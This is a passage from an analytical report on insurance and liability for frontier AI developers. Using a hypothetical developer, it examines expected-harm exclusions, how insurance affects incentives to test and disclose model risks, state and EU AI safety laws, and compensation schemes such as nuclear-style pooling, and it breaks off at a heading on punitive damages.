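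The trial also leaves much unknown. A side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 has only a 26% chance of appearing among 3,000 patients. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 will suffer an injury that the trial probably missed. The liver damage may also turn out to be many times more common among ordinary patients than in the trial. Large companies buy insurance mainly for surprises like these.

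One policy they use is the Bermuda Form. In the mid-1980s, American companies had trouble finding enough liability insurance, and a group of them backed two new insurers in Bermuda, ACE and XL, which developed the form's wording. ACE now trades as Chubb, and XL belongs to AXA. The form is meant for losses that a company can't easily pay itself, so it usually pays only the part of a loss above a large amount that the company or other insurers cover first.

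The form does not cover injury that the insured expected or intended, but this exclusion depends on how much injury the insured expected. If a company has experienced or expects a certain level or rate of injury from a product, injury at that level or rate stays uninsured. The company can still be covered for injury that is fundamentally different in kind, or that occurs at a level or rate "vastly greater in order of magnitude". Details vary between editions and negotiated versions, so a buyer has to check its own policy.

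The Bermuda Form also helps with hazards that emerge over several years. A company can report many injuries with one cause as a single occurrence, and injuries from that cause then fall under the policy in force when it gave notice. A company that discovers a fault in 2027 and reports it promptly can therefore keep its 2027 cover for later victims, but it still has to correct the fault, or later injuries may count as expected. Under the standard American form, an injury in 2028 falls under the 2028 policy, and the insurer may have added an AI exclusion by then.

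The form usually adopts New York law with some changes, which avoids the California rule under which Meta lost its defence funding. It also usually sends disputes to private arbitration in London, so outsiders learn little about how arbitrators have interpreted "vastly greater". A new buyer cannot look up what ratio has been enough, which makes the clause harder to rely on.

One drug dispute did become public, though it concerned a different issue. Patients in North America blamed Seroquel, an AstraZeneca antipsychotic, for diabetes and other illnesses. AstraZeneca's captive insurer tried to recover settlements and defence costs from XL and ACE, under wording based on the Bermuda Form but governed by English law. In 2013 the English Court of Appeal held that the captive had to show that AstraZeneca was actually liable to the patients, and that it could not recover the cost of defending claims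 for which there was no liability. A developer that wins most of its cases after expensive trials could therefore recover very little under such a policy. It should insist on wording that covers reasonable settlements and defence costs whether or not it was liable.

### Thirty injuries forecast, 900 suffered

Suppose Larkfield had bought its $300 million of cover on the Bermuda Form, with no AI exclusion. Its release memo forecasts 30 serious injuries a year. In June 2027 a faulty update makes the model misread the units in questions about medicines, and by the end of the year 900 users have been seriously injured. In earlier examples, only one injured user in ten received compensation. These injuries share an obvious cause, which would make claims much easier to prove, so suppose all 900 users receive compensation, averaging $250,000 each.

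| | Injuries | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Total for the year | 900 | $225 million |
| Expected, so uninsured | 30 | $7.5 million |
| Insured | 870 | $217.5 million |

The insured part of the loss is within the policy limit. If the policy required Larkfield to bear the first $25 million of any insured loss, the insurers would pay $192.5 million. Either way, the forecast now mainly determines where Larkfield's cover begins, instead of causing as much trouble as it would under the standard form.

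The insurers' best reply would be that the memo gives a range of 4 to 108 injuries as well as the central figure of 30. Nine hundred injuries is 30 times the central figure but only about eight times the top of the range. If "order of magnitude" means a factor of ten, the insurers could say that the year was not vastly worse than Larkfield had thought possible. If that argument failed, they could still try to deduct 108 injuries instead of 30, which would cut the insured part to $198 million. Larkfield should therefore agree on the expected number with its insurers when it buys the policy, and write it into the contract with the date and the number of users.

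The number of users matters because the form refers to both a level and a rate. If Larkfield grew to three billion users and its model hurt 300 of them in a year, the level would be ten times the forecast, but the rate would still be one in ten million. Larkfield would cite the level, but the insurers would have the better argument in citing the rate, because the product would have turned out no worse than expected.

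The clause protects Larkfield least in a moderately bad year. With 250 injuries, Larkfield would owe $62.5 million, and the insurers could argue that injuries were not vastly greater than forecast, even at eight times the number. Larkfield might then pay the full amount, whereas after 900 injuries it would pay only $7.5 million plus any amount it had agreed to bear first. A fixed trigger, such as cover for everything above 60 injuries, would remove this gap, though the insurers would charge for it.

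### Comparing the choices

Larkfield can combine these kinds of cover, but each is easier to understand alone. The amounts below assume a $300 million limit for the general liability policies and the Bermuda Form, $50 million for the specialist policy, and $50 million in a captive. They ignore any amount Larkfield has to pay first.

| Choice | Pays if 30 are injured ($7.5 million) | Pays if 900 are injured ($225 million) | Pays after a hospital attack (over $500 million) | How it can fail |
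|---|---|---|---|---|
| General liability, no AI exclusion | $7.5 million | $225 million | $300 million | A court finds no accident, or finds that Larkfield expected the harm |
| General liability with CG 40 47 | Nothing | Nothing | Probably nothing | It fails at once for nearly any claim about the model |
| Specialist AI policy | Up to $7.5 million | Up to $50 million | Up to $50 million | The limit is too low, or Larkfield breaks a condition of cover |
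| Bermuda Form, no AI exclusion | Nothing | $217.5 million | $300 million | The year is bad but not vastly worse than forecast |
| Captive | $7.5 million | $50 million | $50 million | Larkfield's own money runs out |

Larkfield loses little by giving up cover for the 30 forecast injuries, because any insurer would charge more than the $7.5 million it expected to pay out for them.

For the 900-injury year, however, insurance can be cheaper than a captive. Suppose such a year has a one-in-a-hundred chance. The insurers' expected cost is about $2.2 million a year, and they might charge several times that because they have little experience of AI claims. To get the same protection from a captive, Larkfield would have to set aside $217.5 million. If that money would have earned eight percentage points more a year in the business than in the captive, the captive would cost $17.4 million a year.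 Insurance would be cheaper even at seven times the insurers' expected cost.

A sensible programme for Larkfield would therefore pay for the forecast injuries from the company's own funds or a captive, use a specialist policy for moderately bad years and buy Bermuda-style cover for extreme ones. At $250,000 per injury, a $50 million specialist policy would pay for 200 injuries beyond the 30 that Larkfield expects. If 250 injuries occurred, Larkfield would pay $12.5 million instead of $62.5 million. This works only if the specialist policy covers bodily injury caused by the model and does not exclude, as expected harm, the same injuries that the Bermuda insurers refuse.

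Insurers can also narrow the programme at each renewal. They often exclude a particular drug once claims over it start to increase, and Larkfield's insurers could add the CG 40 47 exclusion for 2028 as soon as they heard about the faulty update. Larkfield should still have its 2027 cover for that update if it had given proper notice, but it would have to pay for the next unexpected fault with only its own money and whatever cover a specialist insurer would sell it.

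## Deciding what to test, record and publish

Nearly every document that an insurer could use against Larkfield exists because somebody ran a test, counted injuries or wrote a memo. Its executives might reasonably ask whether they would be better off with fewer such documents. That depends on how much the company would save by knowing less, and on how much ignorance the law still allows.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

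Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that American injury law penalises companies for studying their products. More than 80% of the chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research behind them, which Wagner blamed partly on the rule that victims must prove a product caused their illness. That proof requires scientific research, and the manufacturer is usually best placed to do it. A manufacturer that does no research can generally avoid liability, while one that tests may give victims the evidence they lacked. Courts also offer no reliable immunity to a company that tested its product thoroughly.

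Wagner's argument concerns harms that take years to appear and could have several causes. Wagner acknowledged that it may not hold for harms that appear immediately. An attack on a hospital is obvious the same day, and investigators may find the attacker's conversations with the model, so a developer's ignorance of Finding A would do little to hide the model's role. Harm from bad medical advice is more like the chemical harms Wagner discussed. If a user's health declines over months, the family has to show that the chatbot's advice, not the original illness, caused the decline.

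Some hazards are also too rare for any test to find. Wagner quotes a calculation that researchers would need six million rodents, half of them as a comparison group, to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. Similarly, for Finding B, Larkfield would have to observe 30 million user-years without a serious injury to be 95% confident that a user's risk of one was below one in ten million a year. No pre-release evaluation can do that, so for this kind of hazard the developer's choice is whether to count injuries after release.

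Economists have studied the same problem with formal models. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, asked when liability gives people enough reason to find out how dangerous their activities are. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, summarise the results. Under strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm however careful it was, the company learns as much about the risk as society would want, because it keeps all the money that the knowledge saves. Under negligence, which makes it pay only if it was careless, the result depends on the exact rule. Ignorance would lower the standard Larkfield had to meet if a court judged its precautions only against dangers the company knew about, but not if the court also asked whether the company should have informed itself.

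Shavell's analysis left out insurance, which changes the answer a great deal.

### One test under five insurance rules

Suppose Larkfield's staff think there is a 10% chance that its next model can shut down a common type of hospital ventilator. If it can, and nobody fixes the problem, there is a 2% chance that Larkfield will owe victims $500 million. A $3 million fix would cut that chance to 0.4%. A $200,000 test would show for certain whether the model has the ability.

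Without insurance, not testing has an expected cost of $1.0 million (10% × 2% × $500 million). Testing costs $0.2 million, plus a 10% chance of paying $3 million for the fix and still facing $2 million of expected liability (0.4% × $500 million). That comes to $0.7 million, so Larkfield should test. Fixing the model without testing it would cost $3.2 million on average, because there would usually be no problem to fix.

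The table compares the two choices under different insurance rules. It leaves out the premium, except in the last row, where testing reduces it.

| Larkfield's insurance | Expected cost of not testing | Expected cost of testing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.0 million | $0.7 million |
| Pays whatever Larkfield knows | 0 | $0.5 million |
| Does not pay if Larkfield actually knew of the hazard | 0 | $0.7 million |
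| Does not pay if Larkfield knew or ought to have known | $1.0 million | $0.7 million |
| Pays whatever Larkfield knows, and the insurer passes on its savings | 0 | A gain of $0.3 million |

Insurance itself accounts for most of the lost incentive to test. Testing saves Larkfield $0.3 million if it is uninsured but costs it $0.5 million if it is fully insured, a swing of $0.8 million. A rule that removes cover for actual knowledge makes testing only another $0.2 million less attractive. The rule's one good effect is that a developer that already knows of the hazard would rather pay for the fix than face the whole liability alone. Without the rule, a fully insured developer has no financial reason to fix the model, even after a bad result.

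If the policy excludes hazards that Larkfield ought to have known about, testing becomes worthwhile again, because Larkfield has no cover for this hazard whether it tests or not.

In the last row, Larkfield keeps its cover and still has an incentive to test. The fix reduces the insurer's expected payments from $1.0 million to $0.2 million. Larkfield comes out ahead if the insurer passes on the full $0.8 million, and needs at least $0.5 million of it to make testing worthwhile. The insurer also has to know that Larkfield ran the test and that the fix works. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the tools insurers can use to reduce harm, including individual pricing, monitoring and making cover conditional on safety practices. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance on roughly this basis. An insurer cannot reward a developer for evaluation results it never asks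 for, and At-Bay and Admiral do not ask for them on their forms.

Several things are missing from this example, and some of them would reverse the answer:

- **The policy limit.** If Larkfield has only $300 million of cover, it bears $200 million of the loss itself. Not testing then costs $0.4 million and testing $0.58 million, so it still has no financial reason to test. That changes once its cover falls below about $188 million. A company with little money has the same problem without any insurance, because it cannot lose more than it owns.
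- **Proof.** Wagner's point was that tests help victims win. Suppose victims would win only half of their cases without a test result but all of them with one. Not testing would then cost an uninsured Larkfield $0.5 million, which is less than the $0.7 million cost of testing.
- **Everything except liability.** Customers may leave after a disaster, and staff may refuse to work on an untested model. Both favour testing.

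The third row is also harsher than the law in most places. A 2% chance of harm is far below practical certainty, so finding the hazard should not trigger the expected-or-intended exclusion in New York or Hawaii. The row better describes a policy with a strict prior-knowledge exclusion, or a developer that hid the result from its insurer.

Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that an insured company may refuse even a free test. Suppose an insurer charges Larkfield the average expected loss of $1.0 million if it doesn't test. If it does test, it has a 90% chance of paying nothing and a 10% chance of paying $5 million in total for the fix and a higher premium. The average is $0.5 million, but a cautious company might prefer the certain $1.0 million. Economists call this uncertainty classification risk. It would hardly matter to a frontier developer if the possible bill were $5 million, but it might if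 the bill were $500 million.

There is some evidence from other fields that insurance weakens liability's effect. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research finding that American doctors rarely pay malpractice claims out of their own pockets, and that outside company directors had paid personally in only 13 cases in 25 years. They add that insurers usually reprice policies every year, so a bad record still costs the policyholder something.

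### Making publication compulsory

Larkfield also has to decide what to tell the public. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) compares requiring firms to publish test results with letting them choose. In their model, a firm can pay to learn how much harm its product will cause. If disclosure is voluntary, it publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Customers are suspicious of silence, but they can't tell whether a firm is hiding bad results or never ran the test.

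Suppose six of ten developers test their models, and two of those six find serious hazards. The four with good results publish them, and the other six developers say nothing. Customers know that some of the silent six are probably hiding bad results but not which ones, so each silent developer loses less business than it would by publishing a bad result. If publication were mandatory, the two with bad results would have to reveal them, and fewer developers might choose to test in the first place.

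Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure of test results can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure makes better use of existing information, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to collect more. In their model, the choice doesn't matter under strict liability, because customers expect full compensation for any harm and so ignore the results.

The model applies better to Finding B than to Finding A. Larkfield's users can stop asking it for medical advice if they read that it is unreliable, but hospital patients did not choose the hospital's model and cannot avoid it. Disclosure can still help these patients if the hospital or a regulator acts on it.

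Polinsky and Shavell also point out that the conflict would disappear if a government could regulate testing perfectly, because it could require both the test and publication of the results. In practice, regulators specify tests crudely. American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test how their products resist a flame for 30 minutes but not whether the smoke is toxic.

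### What the law already requires

Lawmakers have begun to take some of these choices away from frontier developers. The main American rules apply to companies that train models using more than a certain amount of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million.

| Rule | What the developer has to assess | What it has to publish | Who else checks or receives information |
|---|---|---|---|
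| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Catastrophic risks, against thresholds that it sets | Its safety framework, and summaries of assessments and results with each new model | A state office receives incident reports within 15 days and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | A new state office receives incident reports within 72 hours and can write further rules |
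| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | Independent auditors check compliance every year from 2028 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models | Systemic risks, including cyberattacks, using state-of-the-art tests | Summaries, where necessary | The EU's AI Office receives a full report on the model, and outside evaluators usually take part |

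*California SB 53* (2025, in the AGORA online archive of AI laws) requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The developer can put the required summaries in a system card. It may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger the public, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the originals for five years. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it has a defence if it acted reasonably and in good faith.

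New York cut its planned maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois set the same maximums, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains, and California's maximum is $1 million per violation. In the ventilator example, a fully insured Larkfield saves $0.5 million by not testing. A $1 million fine would outweigh that only if the chance of paying it were more than 50%.

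*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes New York's new office as having power to write rules. The office is in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises New York's insurers, so one regulator could eventually compare what a developer tells the state with what it tells its insurer.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that decline to sign the code must still meet the Act's requirements. Signatories agree to keep their records for at least ten years, twice as long as California requires for redacted material. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

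These laws avoid a mistake that Wagner (2004) found in older American rules, which regulated companies more heavily if they had investigated their own hazards. Whether SB 53 applies depends on a company's computing power and revenue, so Larkfield cannot escape it by finding no hazards.

### The hazards these laws miss

SB 53 would require Larkfield to assess much less than its three findings cover. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Finding A concerns criminals who use the model to attack hospitals, so an attack that a person directed would not count. A $500 million loss with 50 or fewer deaths or serious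 injuries would also be too small. The 30 injuries a year in Finding B happen in separate incidents, and the two in Finding C are too few.

The EU code covers more because it lists cyber offence as a risk that signatories must assess, even if the model does not act alone. Signatories are also asked to report serious incidents, which can include serious harm to one person's health, so Finding C might reach the AI Office.

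Even where SB 53 applies, complying with it could weaken a developer's insurance claim. California's test for an accident depends partly on whether the harmful event was "unforeseen", while SB 53 requires developers to assess risks it calls "foreseeable". An insurer could quote a published assessment as proof that the developer foresaw the attack. Larkfield should reply that the purpose of an assessment is to find out whether a serious risk exists. A sentence in the card explaining why staff thought the remaining risk was low would support that reply.

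SB 53 also makes it harder for executives to stay uninformed. Large developers must let safety staff report dangers anonymously inside the company, and must share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. What officers and directors know counts under the known-injury condition, so if an anonymous report mentioned an injured user, Larkfield could hardly argue later that only a junior employee had heard of the case.

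### What a developer can still choose

The most important choice left is how thoroughly to test. A California State Assembly analysis calls SB 53 a "very light-touch approach", and the law lets developers choose their own thresholds and methods. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one kind of question 5% of the time. Twenty trials have a 64% chance of producing at least one, and 100 trials have a 99% chance. A developer that runs 20 trials and sees no dangerous answers can truthfully publish that result, even if it could easily have afforded 100.

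Insurance law sometimes discourages thorough testing. A court in Illinois or Pennsylvania may ask what a careful developer would have found, and the new laws give it evidence for deciding. If most developers run 100 trials and describe the method in their system cards, an insurer can cite those cards to argue that Larkfield should have known about the capability. In states that require actual knowledge, coarse testing is safer for the developer's coverage, unless the developer was deliberately avoiding the answer.

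A developer can also choose how to word a finding, such as "low risk" or "0.5% a year", though the ban on misleading statements limits how far it can soften the finding. Larkfield would usually do better to write the number, how uncertain it is, and what staff did about the problem. A memo containing only "30 injuries a year" hurts the company more than one that adds how many faults staff fixed before release, how small the risk is to each user, and why they released the model. Leaving the memo unwritten is riskier than it looks, because staff can testify about what they knew and SB 53 protects safety employees who report dangers to the state.

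Some developers will try to keep test results secret by claiming legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that the privilege covers employees' communications with the company's lawyers but not the underlying facts. Larkfield could keep its lawyers' advice about Finding C confidential, but not the fact that two users had been injured.

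A separate rule protects documents prepared because of expected litigation. Capital One tried to use it after a data breach to protect a report that its law firm had commissioned from the security company Mandiant. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand the report over, because the bank would have commissioned a similar one even without the prospect of litigation. An evaluation that a developer runs before every release, or because SB 53 requires it, is vulnerable for the same reason. Claiming privilege can also hurt a developer in an insurance dispute. Larkfield's best evidence that it did not expect a hospital attack is its test of the safeguards, and a court is unlikely to let it rely on that test while withholding the rest of the file.

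Outside testers reduce this freedom if they can publish what they find, but the developer still decides whom to hire, how much access to give them and when they start. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outsiders took part in testing, but it does not require them to use any. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

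Illinois tries to fill that gap with audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a broader shift from self-reporting to independent verification. But a compliance audit mainly checks whether a developer followed its own framework, so a developer with a narrow framework could pass without anyone testing for the hazard that later hurts people.

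### Protecting developers that test honestly

An insurer could agree that evaluation results alone will not count as expecting harm, provided the developer discloses them and fixes serious faults by a deadline. This would reassure a developer's lawyers, but the ventilator example shows that it wouldn't give the developer a financial reason to test. Larkfield would be in the same position as a company that is covered whatever it knows, and would save $0.5 million by not testing. The promise works better if Larkfield also loses cover for skipping a test that a careful developer would have run. Not testing would then cost it $1.0 million, compared with $0.5 million for testing and fixing.

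Deciding which tests a careful developer would run is difficult. Insurers could use the EU code or an Illinois audit as the standard, though a small developer might then lose its cover for missing a test that only large companies can afford. In California, section 533 would bar cover for some expected harm whatever the insurer had promised.

Another proposal is to keep some safety analysis out of court. In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 already protects certain reports that hospitals send to specialist safety organisations, so that staff can discuss errors more openly. Ordinary medical records remain available to patients who sue. A similar rule for AI could protect developers that share analyses of failures with each other. Victims' lawyers would object that it hides the best evidence of carelessness, and a developer might put embarrassing results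 in protected reports to keep them out of court. Protecting the analysis but leaving raw test logs and injury reports available to victims who sue would meet much of that objection.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball goes further and proposes that private bodies certify developers that meet their standards, which would protect those developers from some lawsuits. That would answer Wagner's complaint that thorough testing earns no reliable protection. But victims would lose some claims against certified developers, and certifiers might compete for business by being lenient. Developers protected from lawsuits would also have less reason to fix problems they discover after certification.

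Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, favors liability rules that make ignorance more expensive by requiring companies to investigate harms they have deliberately left unstudied. The proposal builds on work by the law professor Alexandra Lahav. It seems better suited to injuries like those in Finding B, where only the developer has the conversations that could show what went wrong. But courts would have to decide how much research is enough, which they are not well equipped to do for a technology that changes every few months.

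### Whether developers have changed their behaviour

There appears to be no public evidence that a frontier developer has dropped a test or withheld a result because of liability or insurance, and the largest companies, at least, have often published findings that an insurer or a victim's lawyer could use against them. When California's legislature passed SB 53, it found that major developers had made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice before the law required it, although not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

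That is less reassuring than it sounds, because outsiders cannot see which tests a company decided not to run. Wagner's evidence about chemicals is similarly limited. It shows that manufacturers did little research, but Wagner only partly blames liability rules, and manufacturers may have had other reasons, such as cost and weak regulation.

The closest evidence that legal worries change what companies write down comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, insurers, security consultants and others. It found that lawyers who manage the response to a data breach often discourage written reports, which leaves companies with less information for preventing the next one. Trout notes that sceptics of regulation by insurance have also found insurers encouraging policyholders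 to avoid liability by hiding information. AI developers work with many of the same law firms and insurers. From 2028, Illinois's auditors may be able to check whether developers also hide information, by comparing their internal logs with what they publish.

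## Writing liability rules when insurance may not pay

If an insurer proves that Larkfield knew too much about the danger to be covered, the people hurt by Larkfield's model may lose more than Larkfield does. Trout cites an estimate that liability insurers make about 90% of all payments to victims of wrongful injury.

Suppose a criminal uses Larkfield's model to attack a hospital network, as in Finding A, and a court orders Larkfield to pay $700 million. Larkfield has $300 million of insurance and could pay another $250 million itself before going bankrupt. If its insurers pay, the victims receive $550 million. If the insurers rescind the policies because Larkfield hid a bad test result, the victims receive only $250 million, though they had no part in hiding it.

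A company that can't pay, which economists call judgment-proof, also has less reason to be careful. Larkfield's staff put the chance of such an attack at 0.5% a year, so the average damage is $3.5 million a year. Without insurance, Larkfield can lose only $250 million, or $1.25 million a year on average. Suppose a better filter would cost $1 million a year and halve the risk. It would prevent an average of $1.75 million of damage a year but save Larkfield only $625,000, so a company that considered only its own finances wouldn't buy it.

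In 2025, Trout asked which developers could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most any company can insure. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft clearly could. Several start-ups probably couldn't, and OpenAI's survival would depend on whether investors put in more money. These companies' finances change fast, but the gap between a liability and what the developer can pay will still depend on who built the model.

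### Making the insurer pay first

Most countries require drivers to carry liability insurance, and many stop the insurer from refusing to pay a victim because of the driver's misconduct. Under Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, an insurer generally has to pay the victim's judgment even if the driver got the policy by lying, but can then sue the driver for the money. Many American states have a similar rule for the minimum cover they require.

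The rule can even cover deliberate harm. In *Hardy v Motor Insurers' Bureau* (1964), a driver injured a security officer by driving off while the officer was trying to question him. The English Court of Appeal let the officer recover from the Bureau, an industry body that pays victims of uninsured drivers, although the driver could not have claimed on any policy himself. But in *Bristol Alliance v Williams* (2012), where a man had crashed into a building on purpose, the same court held that his insurer did not have to pay for the building because his policy excluded deliberate damage. A law that stops insurers from raising a defence therefore does little good if they can write the same defence into the policy as an exclusion.

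For AI, a legislature would therefore have to deal with every test that Larkfield has faced: accident, known loss, expected harm, disclosure and AI exclusions. California would also need an exception to section 533 of its Insurance Code. Congress wrote a rule of this kind for oil spills in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. People harmed by a spill can sue the company that guarantees the polluter's liability, often an insurer. The guarantor can raise the polluter's own defences and the limit on the amount it must pay, but its only other defence is that the polluter caused the spill by wilful misconduct.

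The extra cost to insurers need not be large. If they could otherwise refuse to pay for three in ten hospital attacks, giving up that right would cost Larkfield's insurers an average of $450,000 a year (0.5% × 30% × $300 million), before any repayment from Larkfield. The insurer also takes on the risk that Larkfield can't afford to repay it. That seems fair, because an insurer can check a developer's finances and tests before selling a policy, while hospital patients have no such opportunity.

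The stronger objection is that compulsory insurance gives insurers a veto over who may build AI. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout estimates they would charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit for catastrophe cover of up to a few hundred million dollars. For Larkfield's $300 million, that would be $18 million to $30 million a year, at least 12 times the average loss implied by Larkfield's own estimate. Trout expects hardly anyone to sell cover above about $500 million.

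### The nuclear model

The American nuclear industry had the same problem in the 1950s, and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The current version, *Indemnification and limitation of liability* in the U.S. Code, requires large power reactors to carry the most private liability insurance available on reasonable terms. If an accident at one plant costs more than that insurance covers, every operator has to help pay.

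The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the current figures in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | $500 million per site |
| Payments after an accident | Operators, up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge if that is not enough | Operators, up to 5% more per reactor | About $750 million |

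Liability is capped at that total, a little over $16 billion, and the law commits Congress to decide what further relief to provide. Operators pay the second layer over time. The statute limits each reactor's payments to $15 million a year before inflation, or about $25 million if that limit has risen in line with the overall cap, so collecting the full amount could take more than six years. In the meantime, the NRC can ask Congress for money or borrow from the Treasury.

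After a serious release of radiation, the Act lets the NRC make operators and their insurers give up certain defences. Victims then don't have to prove that the operator was at fault, and their own carelessness doesn't defeat their claims. But under the statute, these waivers bind insurers only for obligations already in their policies, so a waiver would not make an insurer pay for expected harm that its policy excluded.

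In practice, whether insurance covers a known danger depends mostly on the policy's wording. Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, but American Nuclear Insurers sells a separate policy that covers injury, property damage and some clean-up costs caused by the "nuclear energy hazard". Everyone who signs that policy knows that reactors can melt down, so an operator's knowledge of the danger is no reason to refuse a claim. The AI exclusions that insurers are now adding could work the same way if a dedicated AI policy covered what they exclude, but so far the exclusions are spreading much faster than the cover.

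The Act's one big test was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers had $140 million available and paid about $71 million, including living expenses for families who left the area. No accident covered by the Act has come near its limit. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has passed ¥10 trillion, roughly four times the American pool. Critics also see the cap as a subsidy, because operators don't pay for the worst accidents they might cause.

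*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes making AI developers strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Lawmakers might define these by the size of the loss, the type of failure or the kind of target. Only the developer would be liable, so insurers wouldn't have to cover the same disaster under several companies' policies. Developers would have to buy insurance, and their liability would be capped. Trout doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make anyone more careful.

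Frontier AI has far fewer companies to share the cost than the nuclear industry does. Five frontier developers paying $158 million each would raise $790 million, and to match the nuclear industry's $15 billion, each would have to pay $3 billion. Nuclear insurers also cover one well-defined kind of accident, whereas lawyers would fight over whether a particular cyberattack was a critical occurrence, since a great deal of money would depend on the answer.

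### Government backstops

Governments can also share insurers' losses. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, cost insurers about $32.5 billion, many of them stopped covering terrorism. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer terrorism coverage and commits the government to paying part of their losses from a large attack. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its relevant premiums, and the government pays 80% of the rest. If an insurer with $500 million of relevant premiums owed $300 million, it would pay $140 million and the government $160 million.

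A scheme like this would make it easier for Larkfield to find cover, but it wouldn't solve the knowledge problem, because the government reimburses insurers only for what they pay. If Larkfield's insurer rescinds the policy, the government has nothing to reimburse and the victims get nothing from the backstop.

A compensation fund avoids this by paying victims directly. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund does so for oil spills, funded mainly by a tax on each barrel of oil. Trout objects that a careful company pays the same tax per barrel as a careless one, so the fund does nothing to prevent spills. A levy on AI developers' computing power would have the same flaw. For disasters too large to insure privately, Trout prefers that the government charge each developer a premium based on its risk. The government would then have to estimate that risk, and developers would lobby hard for a low figure.

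### Strict liability

Lawmakers could also impose strict liability on developers, which would make it easier for victims to win lawsuits. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, for which courts already impose strict liability.

Strict liability helps victims because they don't have to identify which precaution a developer should have taken inside a model that even its makers don't fully understand. It may also improve their chances of collecting from the insurer, since they no longer need to allege that executives knew of the danger. If a complaint alleges only that the model was defective, the insurer has less to cite when denying coverage.

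But strict liability doesn't change the insurance tests. A court would still ask whether the harm was an accident and whether Larkfield expected it, because those questions concern the event and the company's state of mind, not fault. Strict liability could also make the known-loss rule harder to satisfy. If it meant that each of the 30 users injured a year under Finding B was paid $1 million, instead of one in ten, Larkfield's expected bill would rise from $3 million to $30 million a year. The chance of at least one payment would rise from 95% to nearly 100%, and an insurer in Illinois would argue that Larkfield had reason to know of a probable loss when it renewed its policy.

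### The European Union's new product rules

Europe is about to apply a form of strict liability to AI. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, which would include the version of Larkfield's model released worldwide in January 2027. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate directive on AI liability, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

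A claimant must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to show carelessness. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proving it excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. An injured user's lawyer could therefore obtain Larkfield's evaluation logs, and Larkfield's insurer could ask for them too.

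Companies keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed while the product was under their control, though countries can withdraw it for some products. If Larkfield's own tests had found that the model recommended ten times the maximum dose of a heart drug, the defence would fail. It would probably also fail if Larkfield had never run the test but another developer had published a method that would have caught the error. Not knowing about a defect therefore protects a developer much less than it would under a rule based on what the developer actually knew. Larkfield's general forecast of 30 injuries is less damaging to the defence, because it shows that some dangerous errors remained but not that anyone could have found this one.

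The directive would help the victims of Finding A less. Only people can claim, so hospitals could not, and damage to hospital equipment isn't covered because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes. Injured patients could claim if they showed that weak safeguards made the model defective, and Larkfield couldn't reduce what it owed them by blaming the criminal. The directive doesn't require insurance, but it lets countries set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money.

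### Punitive damages for what might have happened

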